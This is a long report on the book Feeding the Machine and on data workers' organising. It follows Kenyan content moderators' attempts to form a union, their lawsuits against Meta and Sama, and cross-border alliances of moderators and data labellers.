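# James Muldoon's proposals for worker organising and collective power against AI firms

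## The book's diagnosis and its four proposals

James Muldoon, an associate professor in management at the University of Essex, wrote *Feeding the Machine* (Canongate, 2024) with Mark Graham and Callum Cant. Most of the book describes the jobs of people whose labour goes into artificial intelligence, and the last chapter proposes four ways to change those jobs. It argues that workers should organise and link their organisations across countries, the public should press companies over conditions, governments should set binding minimum standards, and workers should have a share in running firms.

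Graham is professor of internet geography at the Oxford Internet Institute and directs Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of ten on their working conditions. Cant is a senior lecturer in management at the University of Essex. The university's page *Callum Cant* also lists him as an editor of *Notes from Below*, which publishes studies of work from workers' point of view.

The book began with a Fairwork visit. Graham told NU-Q Views, a publication of Northwestern University in Qatar, that Fairwork had started with digital labour platforms and then applied its method to an outsourcing firm in Kenya that marketed its services as ethical AI. The firm gave the researchers full access. They found workers in tears, and the three colleagues decided that an academic report would not be enough. Muldoon gave much the same account in *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, an October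 2024 interview with the labour journalist Sarah Jaffe. He said the visits took place in Kenya and Uganda, and compared the annotation centre there to a digital sweatshop.

### Data work and who buys it

Data work is the human labour of labelling, checking and filtering the data on which AI systems and online platforms depend. Data annotators label images, video, text or sound so that a model can learn from them. For example, someone has to mark the traffic lights in many street photographs before a driverless car can tell a traffic light from a street sign. Content moderators review posts, images or a model's outputs and remove what breaks the rules, and much of what they look at is violent or sexual. Data workers also support finished products. *What's behind the AI boom?* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion article adapted from the book, explains that when Siri does not recognise a command,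 or facial recognition software cannot confirm who someone is, the case often goes to a human worker. The article puts the number of workers in the industry in the millions and says that nobody has an exact count.

A lead firm such as Meta can contract this work out to an outsourcing firm, which hires the workers, sets their shifts and targets, and pays them. Outsourcing firms compete for these contracts by keeping prices low. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, retells the case of Mercy, a Kenyan moderator in the book. She spends eight to ten hours a day on 500 to 1,000 videos, which can include suicides, torture and beheadings. One day she saw that the victim in a video of a fatal car accident was her grandfather.

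Secrecy extends along the whole chain. Graham said in the NU-Q Views interview that companies bind one another with non-disclosure agreements, and that an annotation firm may get an order to label ten million images in a certain way by a certain date without learning what product they are for. Its workers may then not know which lead firm to complain to.

The authors report that the annotators they interviewed in Kenya and Uganda worked ten-hour days for less than $2 an hour, though the interviewer for NU-Q Views writes of 14-hour shifts at a Kenyan centre. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Feeding the Machine*, one annotator from rural Uganda earned $1.16 an hour. In March 2026, 404 Media reported that the workers Kenya's Data Labelers Association is trying to organise often earned just a few dollars a day.

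These figures need a local comparison, which the newspaper article does not give. Outsourcing firms do offer one. Sama, which runs centres in East Africa, describes itself as a company that pays living wages and reduces poverty. Graham does not deny that the alternative to a bad job can be worse. In *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* (Graham, 2024), an interview with his own institute, he cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that people whom no capitalist exploits are far more miserable than those whom capitalists do exploit. He uses it to explain why regulators in poorer countries hesitate to raise standards.

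Other data workers find their tasks through an online platform rather than an outsourcing firm. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces the work of Posada, a Yale scholar who studied Venezuelans as they took up this work during their country's economic collapse. Many such platforms pay by the task, and Posada argues that similar terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. The lack of an outsourcing firm matters for any plan based on unions, because someone who labels images alone at home has no shared workplace and often no employer to bargain with.

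### From extraction to unequal power

The authors call AI an "extraction machine". Muldoon explained to Jaffe that companies take raw materials, labour and what he calls our collective intelligence, repackage them, and sell the result at a profit. They get some of these inputs cheaply and others for nothing. In Ireland the authors met a voice actor who had discovered that someone had used AI tools to copy her voice without her knowledge. In Iceland they visited data centres, which together use more electricity than all the country's households. The authors extend the idea to workplaces that merely use AI. They interviewed British warehouse workers whose employers used AI systems to direct them, and argue that such systems simplify jobs and make people work harder and faster.

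So the term covers a great deal. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped reproduces, the authors write that all these workers are "united in all being directed by the logic of extraction". The programme relies on this strong claim. The book's main characters include a machine learning engineer in London as well as the Ugandan annotator. They may not want the same things from a lead firm, and the engineer may not be willing to take a risk for the annotator, even if both work for somebody else's profit. Ethics Unwrapped, which recommends the book, expects many readers to find it a somewhat "overwrought" attack on capitalism.

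The authors attribute annotators' bad conditions to unequal power. The largest companies control the data centres, undersea cables and chips needed to train a large model, which the book calls infrastructural power. The workers have very little power in comparison. Muldoon points to their short-term contracts and to the ease with which a lead firm can send the work to another country, which also pushes local managers to keep their staff in line so as not to lose the contract. He traces companies' choice of places such as Kenya, India and the Philippines to colonial rule, which left English speakers there and, in his account, poverty and few better jobs.

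Graham calls the imbalance of power the root cause of data workers' problems, and he doubts that anyone will meaningfully address those problems unless workers build collective power "in movements and institutions". He bases this on history, in which lasting social change has often come from a critical mass of organised people pushing for new policies.

If workers are weak because companies can easily replace them, that also makes it hard for them to organise. Graham concedes that there are no easy ways to do it, but says workers must organise across countries because isolated efforts are unlikely to last. Unequal power alone also doesn't show that workers' organisations should come before law. Graham himself thinks regulators in rich countries, where most of the customers are, could play an outsized role in setting standards. The case for putting organising first must rest on the claim that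 laws and company promises tend to fail when nobody on the spot has the strength to enforce them. That claim is plausible and can be partly tested against the history of the past few years.

### Two rival ways of worrying about AI

Muldoon contrasts his account with that of Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how technology companies gather data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it. He told Jaffe that his disagreement with Zuboff is more about capitalism than surveillance. He reads her as believing that we could return to a healthier, more consumer-friendly capitalism, possibly modelled on Apple, as a company that makes good products and listens to its customers. But a company can please its users and still treat the people who make its products badly. Muldoon sees surveillance as only the latest form of capitalism's inherent tendencies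 towards extraction and the exploitation of workers and the environment.

This is Muldoon's reading, and it is a little unfair to Zuboff, who also looks to democratic law to restrain the companies. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because the book's own programme includes consumer pressure. The authors want buyers to demand better conditions for workers, whereas Zuboff, as Muldoon reads her, wants companies to serve buyers better.

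In the 2024 interview about the book, Graham also disagreed with people who worry mainly about AI catastrophe. Graham said that much of the discussion has been about existential risks in the medium or long term, while "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present". Critics who share Muldoon's and Graham's focus on present harms often add that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants still put present dangers such as bias, misinformation and job loss first, even after reading apocalyptic warnings. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich news release that the debate should not be "either-or" and that people need to understand both the immediate and the potential future challenges.

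This is good evidence about public concern. It does not address every version of the complaint, because a study of ordinary people's worries cannot show what legislators spend their time on or where funders send their money.

### What the four proposals ask, and of whom

The Los Angeles Times article, which all three authors signed, is the fullest short statement of the programme. They set no targets in it, so any test of a proposal has to be based on what it is meant to achieve.

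First, the authors want workers and unions to build and connect organisations that exercise workers' collective power. Local unions and workers' associations should become lasting institutions, and campaigns should cross national borders and join blue-collar and white-collar workers throughout AI's production networks. In the interview with Jaffe, Muldoon said leverage might come from workers whom a process can't do without. For example, when an app's software fails, some workers check users' identities by hand within five or ten seconds, and they can halt the process by striking. Other workers can raise the alarm about what their company does, as the No Tech for Apartheid campaign has done over technology companies' contracts with Israel. An annotator preparing a dataset for next month has much less leverage than an identity checker, because the order can wait or go elsewhere.

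The proposal succeeds if an organisation outlives the dispute that created it and wins a collective agreement, which is a settlement on pay and conditions that the employer signs with the union. Registering a union or filing a lawsuit would be only a beginning. Outsourced moderators in Kenya have tried to form such an organisation. The proposal also aims to connect workers, and that part succeeds if workers in different countries, or engineers and annotators, change what a company does by acting together.

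The second proposal is for civil society groups and social movements. Because companies build AI into consumer goods and services, the authors see an opening to press them to guarantee minimum pay and conditions for everyone in the supply chain. Graham is thinking of the anti-sweatshop campaigns that shifted responsibility for garment workers onto clothing brands, though he grants that they did not end sweatshops. He also told NU-Q Views that individual consumers can do very little, and put his hope in student groups, associations and unions that attach conditions to what they buy. Graham has a stake in this approach because Fairwork's scores are a way of applying such pressure.

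A public pledge by a lead firm is weak evidence of success. Stronger evidence would be standards for pay, hours and mental health care written into the lead firm's contracts with outsourcing firms, with independent confirmation that workers received what the contracts promised. A lead firm that drops a contractor in response to a scandal protects its own reputation, but the workers may lose their jobs.

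The third proposal turns to governments, because some companies can ignore their customers' opinion. The authors want legally binding minimum standards for all workers. A country that acts alone risks losing the work, so they call for global agreements, such as a convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, that would cover and update fundamental rights at work. They also ask for a closer look at the European Union's supply chain directive, which makes large companies look for and address abuses among their suppliers. Such a law applies to the buyer, who cannot escape it simply by choosing a cheaper country. An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, so its adoption would be a modest gain. The proposal works when a binding rule covers data workers in practice and an authority or a court uses it to make a company raise wages, change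 conditions or pay compensation.

The fourth proposal is to give workers a share in governing the firm, either through cooperatives that they own and manage together or through company boards on which they hold half the seats and an equal share of power. The authors do not say who should bring this about. Workers could found a cooperative themselves, but giving them half the seats on Meta's board would require either a law or the shareholders' consent. Annotators in a cooperative would own their business but would still have to win contracts from lead firms, probably against cheaper rivals, whereas worker directors at a lead firm could vote on the contracts themselves. A cooperative would succeed if it stayed in business while paying better than ordinary outsourcing firms, and board representation would succeed if workers had enough votes to change a decision, which an advisory council would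 not give them.

In the Los Angeles Times article, the authors warn that even if all four proposals succeeded, global capitalism could still stand in the way, because capitalists facing such restrictions have in the past threatened to withdraw investment unless they could negotiate better terms. They answer only that this threat should not stop people from defending workers' rights together. The book is more ambitious. Seaton (2026), in *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant*, a review in a journal on science and Christian faith, counts five strategies in the closing chapter, "Rewiring the machine", and the fifth is about what capitalism itself might look like.

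That fifth strategy fits Muldoon's objection to Zuboff. If extraction is inherent to capitalism, the four proposals can limit it but not end it, and companies will keep looking for ways around each limit. A wage rise in Nairobi does workers little good if the contract is moved elsewhere the following year, so the four tests are most informative when applied some time after a company has signed an agreement or a law has come into force.

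## Forming a union among outsourced moderators in Kenya

Content moderators in Nairobi began trying to form a union in 2019, five years before *Feeding the Machine* came out, so there has been time to see how well the book's first proposal works in practice. Kenya is a good place to try, at least on paper, because its constitution gives every worker the right to form and join a union, according to Oraro & Company Advocates' *Legal Analysis of Trade Union Recognition and Collective Bargaining* (2026).

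Several steps separate that right from a pay settlement. Organisers have to find members, hold a founding vote and get the Registrar of Trade Unions to register the union. An employer then has to recognise it by signing an agreement to deal with it as the workers' representative. The Labour Relations Act requires an employer to do this once the union represents a simple majority of the employees who could join. The two sides bargain over pay and conditions only after recognition.

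### Finding members at Sama, 2019

Daniel Motaung came to Nairobi from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama, which moderated Facebook posts for Meta. He and more than 100 colleagues started a group called the Alliance and tried to negotiate over pay and mental health care, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023), which gives the organisers' side. Finding members was apparently easy because the moderators shared a workplace and could compare complaints.

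The group threatened to strike. According to the Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*, Sama fired Motaung, accused him of endangering its relationship with Facebook, and told the other participants they were expendable. The other participants then stood down.

Sama, however, says it fired Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. No court has yet decided who is right. But Sama also complained that his actions put its relationship with Meta at "great risk", which fits the pressure on local managers that Muldoon describes. Moderators ought to have some leverage because violent posts need urgent attention, but the Alliance gave up before it could find out how much.

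Many moderators had more to lose than their wages, as Sama also employed people from other African countries. An Ethiopian moderator who had survived prison and torture at home told Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, that going back was out of the question. The problem has continued since Sama stopped moderating content. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, the lawyer Mercy Mutemi accuses the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance of telling Kenyan immigration officials that its foreign recruits have come for training. She says these workers are afraid to complain because they think the company will use their lack of papers against them. Teleperformance did not respond to the broadcaster.

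### The founding vote, May 2023

When moderators tried again, they had much more publicity and fewer jobs to protect. TIME magazine had published Motaung's story in 2022. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre, cutting over 200 jobs, and the Meta contract went to Majorel, a Luxembourg firm that later merged with Teleperformance.

On 1 May 2023 moderators met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register the African Content Moderators Union. TIME put the attendance at more than 150 and the Nation at 200. Those present had worked for Sama or Majorel on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, and covered 14 African languages, so the new union had a wider base than the Alliance. They still had to register the union, so TIME's report that they had "pledged to establish" it was more accurate than the Nation's report that they had established it.

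Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit that also supports the moderators' court cases, paid for the event with Superrr Lab, a German nonprofit. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation fund part of Foxglove's work. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya also gave its support, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. People who earn $1.50 an hour, or have just lost their jobs, can hardly hire a hotel hall themselves. But because outsiders paid, the full hall is weak evidence that the union could support itself on members' dues.

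A committee of six former employees had organised the vote, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. Employers couldn't fire them for organising, but they also didn't count towards a majority at any firm, so the union still needed current employees as members. By October 2023 the organisers put its membership at about 400, according to Context's *Mental trauma*. The Japan Times reported that some members feared losing their jobs if their employers found out.

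### Registration and recognition

James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator at Majorel and the committee's secretary, told Nonprofit Quarterly in 2024 that the organisers had submitted a promoter certificate for the union and drafted its constitution. Nearly a year after the vote, the ministry had not replied. Oyange blamed a coalition of technology companies, outsourcing firms and the government, and cited photographs of outsourcing managers with cabinet secretaries. The photographs are weak evidence of a coalition, and slow administration could also explain the lack of reply.

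It is unclear whether the union is now registered. Oyange's 2024 account of the application seems to be the latest public one, and no later report appears to give a membership figure or name an employer that bargains with the union. The press has covered the moderators' lawsuits heavily, so a registration or a first collective agreement would probably have made the news. In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent Teleperformance a formal notice over working conditions. The Kenyans who spoke to Radio France Internationale at the time came from Mutemi's Oversight Lab and the Data Labelers Association. One of their complaints was that the company uses anti-union practices.

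In Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023), a Sama spokesperson said the company had applauded the news of the union and would "happily engage" with one. Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta by then, so the promise required little of it.

Even a registered union can fail to win recognition from an employer. In Kenya Law's *Communication Workers Union of Kenya v Speedaf Logistics Kenya* (2026), the union that had backed the moderators said it had recruited 174 employees of a logistics company by February 2025 and sent the company a draft recognition agreement. The company declined to sign. The union reported a dispute to the labour ministry, and the court did not rule until January 2026. If that union's rules allow it to admit moderators, joining it might have spared them the wait for registration, though they would still have had to win recognition from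 each firm. *Data Workers Organizing* describes Richard Mathenge, a co-founder of the moderators' union who had worked on ChatGPT at Sama, as favouring an umbrella body for moderators and tech workers across Africa.

Organisers have meanwhile suffered for their prominence. Oyange applied for a job in 2023, passed the interview and got the recruiter's approval, then heard nothing. A contact in the company's leadership told him that his name was all over the internet as a campaigner for workers' rights and that hiring him would complicate things. This is only his account of one application, but it shows how employers can retaliate without a dismissal that a court could examine. Asked what the union had achieved, Oyange mentioned a slight, temporary improvement in one market. He said conditions had generally worsened since, especially after the merger of Majorel and Teleperformance.

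### Who counts as the employer

Without union recognition, the moderators could not make any company negotiate, but they could sue. The lawsuits raised the question of whether Meta was also their employer, which a union would have faced too. An agreement with Sama alone would have left the moderators dependent on the price Meta paid Sama, which Meta had not promised to keep paying.

Motaung sued both companies in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking, union-busting and poor mental health support. He asked for compensation and an order giving outsourced moderators the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees, the kind of demand a union might have made in bargaining with Meta. In a later case, moderators alleged that they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in other countries earned $18 to $20.

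Meta's lawyers answered that the company "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer, and that Kenyan courts could not try a company not registered in Kenya. Motaung's side replied that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems, worked closely with Meta's staff, and had their screen time and movements tracked by Meta's software. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Its late founder, Leila Janah, had defended its wages by arguing that paying substantially more would distort local labour markets. Sama, Meta and Majorel have also said that professionals looked after moderators' mental health at work.

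### The rulings since 2022

Meta's argument that the court had no jurisdiction to hear the case took up the first years. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to drop Meta from Motaung's case. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports that Gakeri thought it premature to strike out the claim. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, explains that the judge was persuaded partly because Meta offers its products to the public in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In January 2024 Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve court papers on Meta abroad.

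The moderators who lost their jobs at Sama brought a second case in March 2023. The Nation counted 184 of them, and other reports give figures between 183 and 187. The moderators say that the redundancies were unlawful and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, none of those who applied to Majorel got an interview. Their lawyers regard the change of contractor as punishment for organising, whereas Meta and Sama presented it as redundancy.

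This second group won the most far-reaching ruling so far. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, as DW reported, partly because they did the work on Meta's own software. Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. The orders were interim and proved hard to enforce. Mediation began in August and collapsed in October. Mutemi, who represents the moderators, said Meta had only been buying time. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Foxglove still called the June ruling the most important one. That is fair in legal terms, but the ruling had not made Meta behave as an employer.

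In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. Meta then planned to appeal to the Supreme Court and asked the labour court to wait. The Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that Justice Mathews Nduma refused. The moderators expected rulings on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

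The latest reported development is an April 2026 ruling in the two cases, which the court now hears together. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination on her statement for the company. The moderators dispute her assertions that Meta took no part in hiring or firing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also summoned witnesses for Sama, refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, and left the hearing date open. Four years after Motaung sued, the judges had settled that the moderators could bring their claims in Kenya but had not made a final finding on how the companies had treated them.

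### Thirty more claimants

The next dispute at Sama was largely about training AI. In April 2026 Meta ended another contract with the firm, and Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Thirty former workers then sued both companies. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes people who labelled images, sound and video, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One says that every item he saw on his first day was sexual, which his job description had not mentioned. He says that when he protested, managers gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. He claims that after details of the project leaked, Sama made the workers redundant to obstruct their grievances.

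The group wants the court to declare the non-disclosure agreement void and to award Sh3.6 billion, about $28 million. They also mention Sh100 million for each worker in the claim, which would total only Sh3 billion for 30 people. The challenge to the agreement may matter more to organisers than the money, because it is hard to recruit people to a union if they risk a lawsuit by describing their jobs. An exit form in the court file bound departing workers to silence about their work for five years. Meta's and Sama's denials concern the older case, not this newer claim, which the court has yet to test.

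### What the June 2026 ruling changes

On 11 June 2026 the labour court ruled in a case involving the Kenya Plantation and Agricultural Workers Union, Raya Vipingo Limited and an outsourcing firm. Omelo and Nyarianya (2026), in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report that outsourced workers may now join a union of their choice and benefit from collective agreements where they are deployed. They can also pay an agency fee for those benefits instead of joining. The account comes from Francis Atwoli, who leads the Central Organisation of Trade Unions (COTU) and has an interest in interpreting the ruling broadly. Atwoli also wants parliament to amend the Labour Relations Act to explicitly cover outsourced labour, which suggests the ruling alone may not be enough.

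The article mentions agriculture, manufacturing, security and cleaning, but not moderation. Atwoli's description does not exclude moderators, but they would gain much less than an agency cleaner in a factory. The cleaner may work beside permanent staff who already have a collective agreement, and can now claim the same terms. Moderators at Sama or Majorel worked in a contractor's centre, and no union is known to have an agreement there or with Meta in Kenya, so they would still have to win a first one.

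The ruling may help the moderators more as an argument in court. If outsourced workers should have the same conditions as workers at the company that uses their work, Motaung has a stronger case for demanding Meta's pay scale. Meta would presumably answer that it has no workplace in Kenya for comparison.

### The government's case for outsourcing jobs

Oyange says officials fear the union will drive away the outsourcing firms, which they see as investors who create jobs for young people. This is an opponent's account of their views, and the ministry does not seem to have publicly explained the delay, but the account fits the government's economic policy. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) reports that the consultancy Genesis counted some 35,000 outsourcing jobs in Kenya and thought the right government support could raise the number to 100,000 within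 three or four years. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs*, the government promoted a $10 million investment pledge in 2026 that came with 2,000 such jobs.

Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has led it to effectively side with Meta. But the government has not entirely ignored the workers' complaints, as it has proposed a law that would make outsourcing firms liable for employees' claims.

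The fear of losing contracts is reasonable, since Sama's 1,108 redundancies followed a decision by one client, Meta. But no recognised moderators' union is known to have existed at Sama when Meta left, so keeping unions out did not save the jobs. Nobody outside Meta can rule out that lawsuits and bad publicity had already made Kenya less attractive, but a recognised union might have settled some of the complaints behind them within Sama, before they reached the courts or the press.

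## Organising across borders and job types

If a union in Nairobi won recognition and a pay rise, the client could still send the work elsewhere. In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI*, Mark Graham describes data work as standardised and easy to move. If regulation raises costs in Kenya, he says, the jobs can go to India, and if the same happens there, to the Philippines. The book therefore calls for workers' organisations to link up, because a client has fewer cheap alternatives if pay rises in several places at once.

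### What a pay rise costs the client

Muldoon estimates that annotating one hour of driving video takes 800 hours of labour, because people have to mark the cars, pedestrians and signs in frame after frame. At $2 an hour, that costs $1,600 in wages. If the annotators win $4 an hour, it costs $3,200.

A company that builds driverless cars may need 1,000 hours of footage, so a difference of $1,600 an hour adds up to $1.6 million, which any manager comparing two quotes will notice. Switching contractors also costs money, because the new one has to train its annotators and will make more mistakes at first. If switching costs the client $100,000, it recovers that after about 63 hours of footage, so it has a strong reason to leave only if its order is large.

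This assumes that the outsourcing firm passes on the whole pay rise, and that annotators in the second country still accept $2. If they also hold out for $4, the client saves nothing by moving. If they settle for $3, it saves $800 per hour of video and needs 125 hours of video to recover the cost of moving. Pay in the two countries therefore doesn't have to be equal, only close enough that moving isn't worthwhile for the client.

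The 800-hour figure is probably out of date for ordinary footage. Software can now propose labels and follow a car from one frame to the next, leaving people to correct mistakes and deal with unusual scenes. How much time this saves depends on the footage and on how many errors the client will tolerate. If it cut the human work to 80 hours, doubling pay would add only $160, and the client would have much less reason to move the contract, but the client would also need only a tenth of the annotators.

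### Stopping the flow and sounding the alarm

Muldoon calls a strike by workers such as the identity checkers "stopping the flow". It suits workers at an "obligatory passing point", his term for a point where a process can't continue until somebody acts. If nobody checks identities, some users can't log in, and the company will hear about it within minutes.

The tactic fails if another team abroad can take over the queue, or if the company lets doubtful users in for a day. The identity checkers would need that other team to refuse the extra work, so they have a practical reason to organise across borders. Content moderators are somewhere in between. Posts arrive all day, and a contractor in Manila can't easily replace people who read Amharic. But Meta could replace Sama without leaving Nairobi, because Majorel was there too.

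Workers can also deliberately work more slowly. Craig Gent, whom Jaffe interviewed together with Muldoon, describes agency workers in a warehouse who earned 70% of what permanent staff earned and had no union. They agreed to work at 70% of the usual speed. They knew roughly how fast that was because a text message each morning confirmed or cancelled their shift based on the previous day's productivity score. The data later showed that they had judged the pace well. Gent mentions no pay rise as a result. Data workers with daily targets could try the same, though a firm that hires on short contracts can decline to renew the slowest workers' contracts.

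"Sounding the alarm" suits staff who object to what their company sells or whom it sells to. No Tech for Apartheid has used this tactic against Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Such campaigns depend on publicity and on the company's wish to keep employees who are hard to replace. They sometimes work. After Google staff petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, the company said in 2018 that it would let the contract end. No Tech for Apartheid has had less success. In October 2024, a year into the war in Gaza, Jaffe remarked on "how unsuccessful we've been".

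Attempts to raise the alarm can fail because management fires the people who speak up, or because nobody with a reason to object knows what the work is for. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, spoke to a data worker who came to believe, while watching the war on Instagram, that labels the worker had produced had helped to train AI weapons. By then the worker could not take the data back. Engineers usually know earlier what a product is for, so they could warn annotators whose non-disclosure agreements and vague instructions keep them from finding out.

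### The moderators' global alliance

On 30 April 2025, moderators from nine countries met in Nairobi to launch the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. UNI Global Union, an international federation that represents service workers in 150 countries, supports the alliance. UNI's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025) quotes people from Kenya, Poland and Türkiye but does not list the nine countries.

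The Turkish case shows why moderators might want such an alliance. Telus, a Canadian outsourcing firm, moderates TikTok videos in Türkiye, and according to UNI it fired union activists there in early 2025. A Telus worker who uses the pseudonym Özlem says that when staff complain about what they have to watch, managers reply that TikTok requires these conditions. If the managers are right, a union that bargains only with Telus can't change much. The alliance plans to run joint campaigns, research health and safety, and give workers a way to bargain with technology companies as well as their contractors.

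At the launch, Benson Okwaro, who leads the Communication Workers Union of Kenya, said investors were welcome in the country as long as they don't harm workers' health, evidently with the fear of relocation in mind. UNI also has a project, Africa Tech Workers Rising, that recruits and trains worker leaders in Nairobi and aims to build a network across the continent. The Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025) describes these aims but no results.

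The alliance's first act came on 18 June 2025, when it asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight mental health protocols throughout their supply chains:

- limits on exposure to disturbing material
- no quotas for the worst content and reasonable quotas for the rest
- regular trauma training for moderators and supervisors
- counselling at any hour, which continues after the contract ends
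- permanent contracts and living wages
- safety committees that workers elect
- stronger protection for migrant workers
- the right to organise and bargain collectively

UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) bases its demands on a survey and in-depth interviews with moderators in six countries, together with lessons from crisis journalism and emergency response. It reports that over 80% of those surveyed wanted their employer to do more for their mental health. It gives no sample size, and a union that recruits respondents through its own contacts will tend to reach the dissatisfied, so the percentage is weak evidence about moderators in general. The interviews are more useful because they show how the problems are connected. Moderators said that productivity bonuses often make up as much as half of their low wages.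 A limit on exposure could therefore cut their income sharply unless basic pay also rose. One moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, so people watched at double or triple speed and skipped meals and toilet breaks.

Unions from all nine countries helped shape the protocols and ratified them. This is an achievement for a new alliance, but the agreement is only among unions. UNI reported no response from the four companies when it published the protocols, and it mentioned no contract containing them in either of its announcements.

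### From Essen to Nairobi

Smaller meetings have sometimes had clearer effects. In August 2024, German and Kenyan moderators held a workshop in Nairobi and invited a group of data labellers. Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*, recalls how impressed the labellers were by the visitors from Essen, who had negotiated modest gains such as breaks away from the screen and special eyewear against eye strain. The Essen workers also had a works council, an elected employee body that German law entitles to a say in such matters. Kenyan workers could make the same demands, but they didn't have the same legal backing.

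SUPERRR Lab, the German nonprofit that had helped pay for the Kenyan moderators' founding vote, published eight joint demands from what was probably the same meeting. It organised the meeting with the Kenyan nonprofit Siasa Place and Germany's development agency. Under the demands in *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*, technology companies would employ moderators directly, abolish the non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from describing their jobs, and give workers access to independent clinicians at any hour. The demands go further than UNI's protocols because a moderator employed directly by Meta would no longer have to prove who the employer is.

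The group also wants uniform standards for benefits and working conditions worldwide, and objects that people elsewhere get a fraction of American or European wages for the same tasks. A Kenyan annotator might hesitate over equal wages, because some clients would have no reason to buy annotation in Nairobi if it cost as much there as in Essen. An organiser on a work platform told Sum and colleagues that the platform's base rate was too low to live on in the United States but could support several generations of a family in other countries. Common rules on rest breaks and counselling seem easier to agree on than a common wage.

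The labellers went home and formed the Data Labelers Association, with Joan Kinyua as president. The German workers' council advised them throughout. They launched the association on 13 February 2025, with money from the AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute (an AI research group) and Turkopticon (an organisation of platform workers). It offers mental health workshops and legal help, and tries to influence legislation. In its first four months it signed a cooperation agreement with two civic organisations and joined the opposition to a bill that Kinyua says would expose workers to exploitation by outsourcing firms and platforms.

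Anyone who labels data can join an association like this, even without a shared employer, which suits people who work alone at home. But the association can't make a company bargain. Kinyua lists no pay rise or agreement with an employer, and admits that the founders underestimated how much money, staff time and planning they would need after the launch. They learned that "visibility doesn't automatically translate to structural change". A year later, the association was still trying to sign up members. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that it held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum in February 2026, partly to recruit. Its aims then included better pay and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

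### Data Workers United

DAIR and SUPERRR Lab have since started a worldwide network with data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States, Germany and elsewhere. In *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) reports that more than a hundred people joined the online opening of Data Workers United in late November 2026. One participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A worker from Venezuela suggested starting to talk to others and gather information, and one from Kenya suggested looking for people going through the same thing.

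Over the next two years the network wants to offer training, bring workers together and support them in disputes with employers. It is also considering a global congress in autumn 2027. The network is only one week old, so these are still only plans. As inspiration, the founders cite works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. Workers organised all of these locally before the network existed.

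The money comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. It can pay for translators and organisers whom annotators could never afford. But the Data Labelers Association is also looking for funders, and an organisation that depends on grants has to keep both its donors and its members interested.

### What American organisers have found

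Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers at 28 workplaces in the United States for about 90 minutes each, asking why they had organised, what had got in their way and what they hoped for next. They found the organisers through social media, the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour conference and personal recommendations.

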